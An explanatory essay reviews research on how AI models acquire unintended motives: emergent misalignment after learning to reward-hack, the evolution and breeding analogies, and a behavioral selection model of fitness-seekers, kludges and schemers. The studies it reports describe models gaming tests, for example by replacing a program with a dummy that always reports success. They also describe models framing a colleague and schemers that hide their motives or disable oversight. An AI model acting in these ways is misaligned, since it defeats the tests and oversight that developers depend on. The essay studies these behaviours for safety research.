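Jose and Stastny also tested whether the permission could come earlier. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model accepted this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it was even more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36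 for the five runs without the documents. When the documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical views with which it had no previous association, the model did adopt those views after learning to cheat. They conclude that such documents can add an association but are less able to override an old one. This is good evidence that an existing link between cheating and bad character helps to spread the misconduct.

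Other groups have found the effect much less reliable. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models often learned to cheat, but wider misalignment varied between models and between tests. One version of Olmo 7B framed a colleague for a violation in 65 per cent of trials of one scenario, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of Betley and colleagues' questions. A comparison model that could not cheat also drifted towards misalignment, so cheating may not account for all of the misalignment. Unlike Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

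Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), found that learning to cheat led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide variety of programming tasks without telling them about any cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on the misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. When the researchers added a prompt that called cheating unsafe and completely unacceptable, the models briefly cheated less, then resumed, and still did not become broadly misaligned.

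Both models do become misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code, so they aren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that training on cheats taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a general character, perhaps because the cheats were so varied. Describing cheats to a model beforehand, as the other studies did, might also turn "reward hacking" into a single trait with bad associations. Neither explanation has much direct evidence. A commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to produce the effect failed and were not published, which would make the effect look more common than it is.

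### Traces of a narrow objective

Narrow fine-tuning also provides some of the best evidence for the objective-first reading. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and also added them to the model's activations while it generated text.

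The differences revealed what the training was about. A model trained on risky financial advice produced words such as "stocks" and "investments", and when the difference was added, it recommended high-growth stocks in reply to an unrelated request. An AI agent with this evidence was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only talk to the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

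The researchers also removed the traces to test whether they helped with the training objective. The models then did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, so the traces helped with the task that training rewarded. Their appearance in unrelated text is a side effect, much like a circuit that runs at positions where it isn't useful. If every training example is about finance, nothing penalises the model for keeping its representation of finance active all the time. Mixing ordinary text into the training added that penalty and mostly removed the traces. The researchers therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as typical, and developers train commercial models on much more varied data.

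For one of the 33 models, knowing the training objective would not have been enough to predict its preference for cats. It was trained to predict sequences of numbers from another model that had this preference, and it developed the same one. The trace in its activations was also related to cats, although the data never mentioned them.

### Ice cream and the wants of machines

People have long used human evolution to argue that trained systems will have unexpected wants. The best-known recent version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it gave people a desire for sex and for sweet, fatty and salty food, not for reproductive success itself. Once people had the means, they used contraception and ate artificial sweeteners,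 which do nothing for reproduction. Aliens who studied early humans might have predicted a taste for sugar, fat and salt, but they would hardly have predicted ice cream, since bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that taste at least as well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the wants of a powerful AI to be as unlike its training target, and as hard to foresee.

The taste for sugar is an adaptation, because it led our ancestors to food that kept them alive, so the argument is less about byproducts than it seems. The taste departs from reproductive success because selection favoured a proxy that used to correlate with it. A desire can therefore be an adaptation and still produce behaviour that its history would not suggest, much as a frog's reflex for catching flies also makes it snap at pellets.

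Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had objected to arguments of this kind before the book appeared. Natural selection affects what a brain learns only indirectly, through genes. Pope estimates that the brain's own learning involves more than a billion updates in 20 years, and most of what it learns is lost when the person dies. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two training runs on different data than one trained model moved to a new environment. We can learn little from the differences in their behaviour about what happens when developers train one model and then use it somewhere new. Pope thinks human learning within a lifetime is a much better comparison than evolution, because gradient descent also adjusts the network that acts.

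This is a strong objection to using human tastes as evidence about how far an AI's wants will drift, but it doesn't show that they won't drift. The agents in CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin, even though there was no genome between the reward and their weights. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist similarly answers that the differences between evolution and training don't affect the lesson. But if the lesson rests on experiments with trained models, the analogy adds little. Others reply to Pope that a model which reasons at great length between updates begins to resemble a brain that learns for years between generations. The resemblance is partial, since training can respond to each step of the reasoning and the model keeps its weights.

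A 2026 proposal compares training to selective breeding rather than natural selection. Developers choose training data and rewards, much as breeders choose animals' surroundings and the traits to reward, whereas natural selection has no plan. Dogs show that selective breeding can work. They have smaller adrenal glands and lower stress hormone levels than wolves, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should do better because it adjusts every weight instead of relying on useful mutations. A language model can also represent ideas such as human welfare, which a dog's genes cannot.

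The proposal includes the caveat that a superintelligent dog might prefer other owners. Critics add that dogs never gain vast new powers after the breeding ends, whereas an advanced AI might, and that nobody can realistically test how a model would act if it could take control. Breeding also produces traits that nobody chose, such as the elaborate roots Fodor's grandmother got when she bred zinnias for their price.

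Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest conclusion depends on the analogy and on two further claims: that some unintended wants are hard to detect and correct, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built its successors. The philosopher Will MacAskill replies that developers, unlike evolution, can watch a model in many carefully chosen situations, look inside it and train again. His reply bears on whether people can find and correct unintended wants, but these advantages do not make the result of a single training run easier to predict.

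### What gets itself selected

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, tries to make such predictions without the analogy to human evolution. It defines a *cognitive pattern* as a computation in the model that influences its actions, and says a pattern is selected when it gains influence. To predict which patterns will end up with the most influence, one draws a causal diagram of training. For a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, one asks what a given pattern would make the agent do and how much those actions would increase the pattern's later influence.

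A motivation, in this model, is a pattern that favours whatever actions it expects to bring about some result. Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible in training:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim for reward, or for something else closely tied to being selected.
- *Schemers* want something in the long run, and seek reward because it keeps them in a position to get it.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower aims that together earn full reward, such as passing tests and flattering users.

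*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that all of these would behave alike in training but could behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable its oversight, while a kludge might just keep flattering people.

This is the problem of the two foraging algorithms again. If two motivations produce the same behaviour, selection on behaviour cannot favour either. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, with selection as the evidence and everything else as the *prior*. In a simple version,

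new odds of A over B = old odds × (success of A / success of B)ⁿ

where n is the number of rounds of selection. Suppose the motivation the developers intended begins 100 times as likely as reward-seeking, and reward-seeking does 1 per cent better in each round. After 100 rounds the intended motivation is still about 37 times as likely, and reward-seeking catches up only after about 463. If the two do equally well, the odds never change.

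The prior therefore has a large influence on which dispositions a model ends up with. Pretraining contributes to this prior. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some cheats that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Simplicity may favour a single general aim over a long list of special ones, while speed may favour habits that need no reasoning about long-term goals. Some people also argue that schemers are likely because so many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. A reader of the post replied that counting goals in this way proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn.

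The post acknowledges that its definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behaviour. Gould and Lewontin would have recognised the danger of an explanation that no behaviour could disprove. But evidence can disprove particular hypotheses within the post's model. For example, developers can credibly offer a trained model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that seeks reward should do it, while one that seeks lasting influence should refuse in order to hide its motivation. Yudelson and Ivanov's models provide a partial test. If they had learned a general drive for reward, they should have improved wherever cheating could earn reward. Instead, they improved mostly on tasks that resembled their training, which suggests a kludge.

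The behavioral selection model has more trouble explaining emergent misalignment. Praising Nazis in conversation did nothing to help the model trained on insecure code produce its training answers, so selection on behaviour can't directly explain the praise. The explanation has to draw on the prior, in this case associations from pretraining. The behavioral selection model also explains little when each change depends heavily on earlier ones, as when an early penalty stops an agent from ever trying a cheat again. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that reflection might be the main source of an AI's motivations, and that future models may also acquire some motivations from one another, as people do through culture.

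### Origin, stability and harm

Byproducts aren't necessarily weak or easy to remove. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had learned to misbehave from insecure code and trained them on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. Misaligned answers to plain questions almost disappeared, but when the prompt asked for a Python string, about 0.4 per cent of answers were still misaligned. Gradient descent changes only what affects the loss on the current data, and the helpful examples may seldom have activated whatever the model had tied to code.

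Inoculation prompts can have a similar byproduct. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this behavior when the model was later given no instructions. When it was given the same instruction again, it called itself Hitler almost every time. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had this effect.

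Rewarded tendencies can be fragile. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model learned to cheat and then stopped, even though cheating was still rewarded. To find out how stable a disposition is, developers have to continue the training and test the model under many prompts, including ones that resemble the data that may have caused the disposition.

The origin of a disposition also doesn't determine how much harm it does. Flattery is an adaptation to what raters like, and it can do real damage when a model agrees with a distressed person's delusions. A fondness for cats that comes from training on number sequences is a byproduct and probably harmless. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a related point about hunger, which selection built into people and which is now fairly cheap to satisfy. It argues that an unintended preference becomes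 dangerous when the best way to fulfil it is to get around the developers' control. It therefore recommends that developers satisfy such preferences where this requires little of them, so that a model has less to gain from escaping their control.
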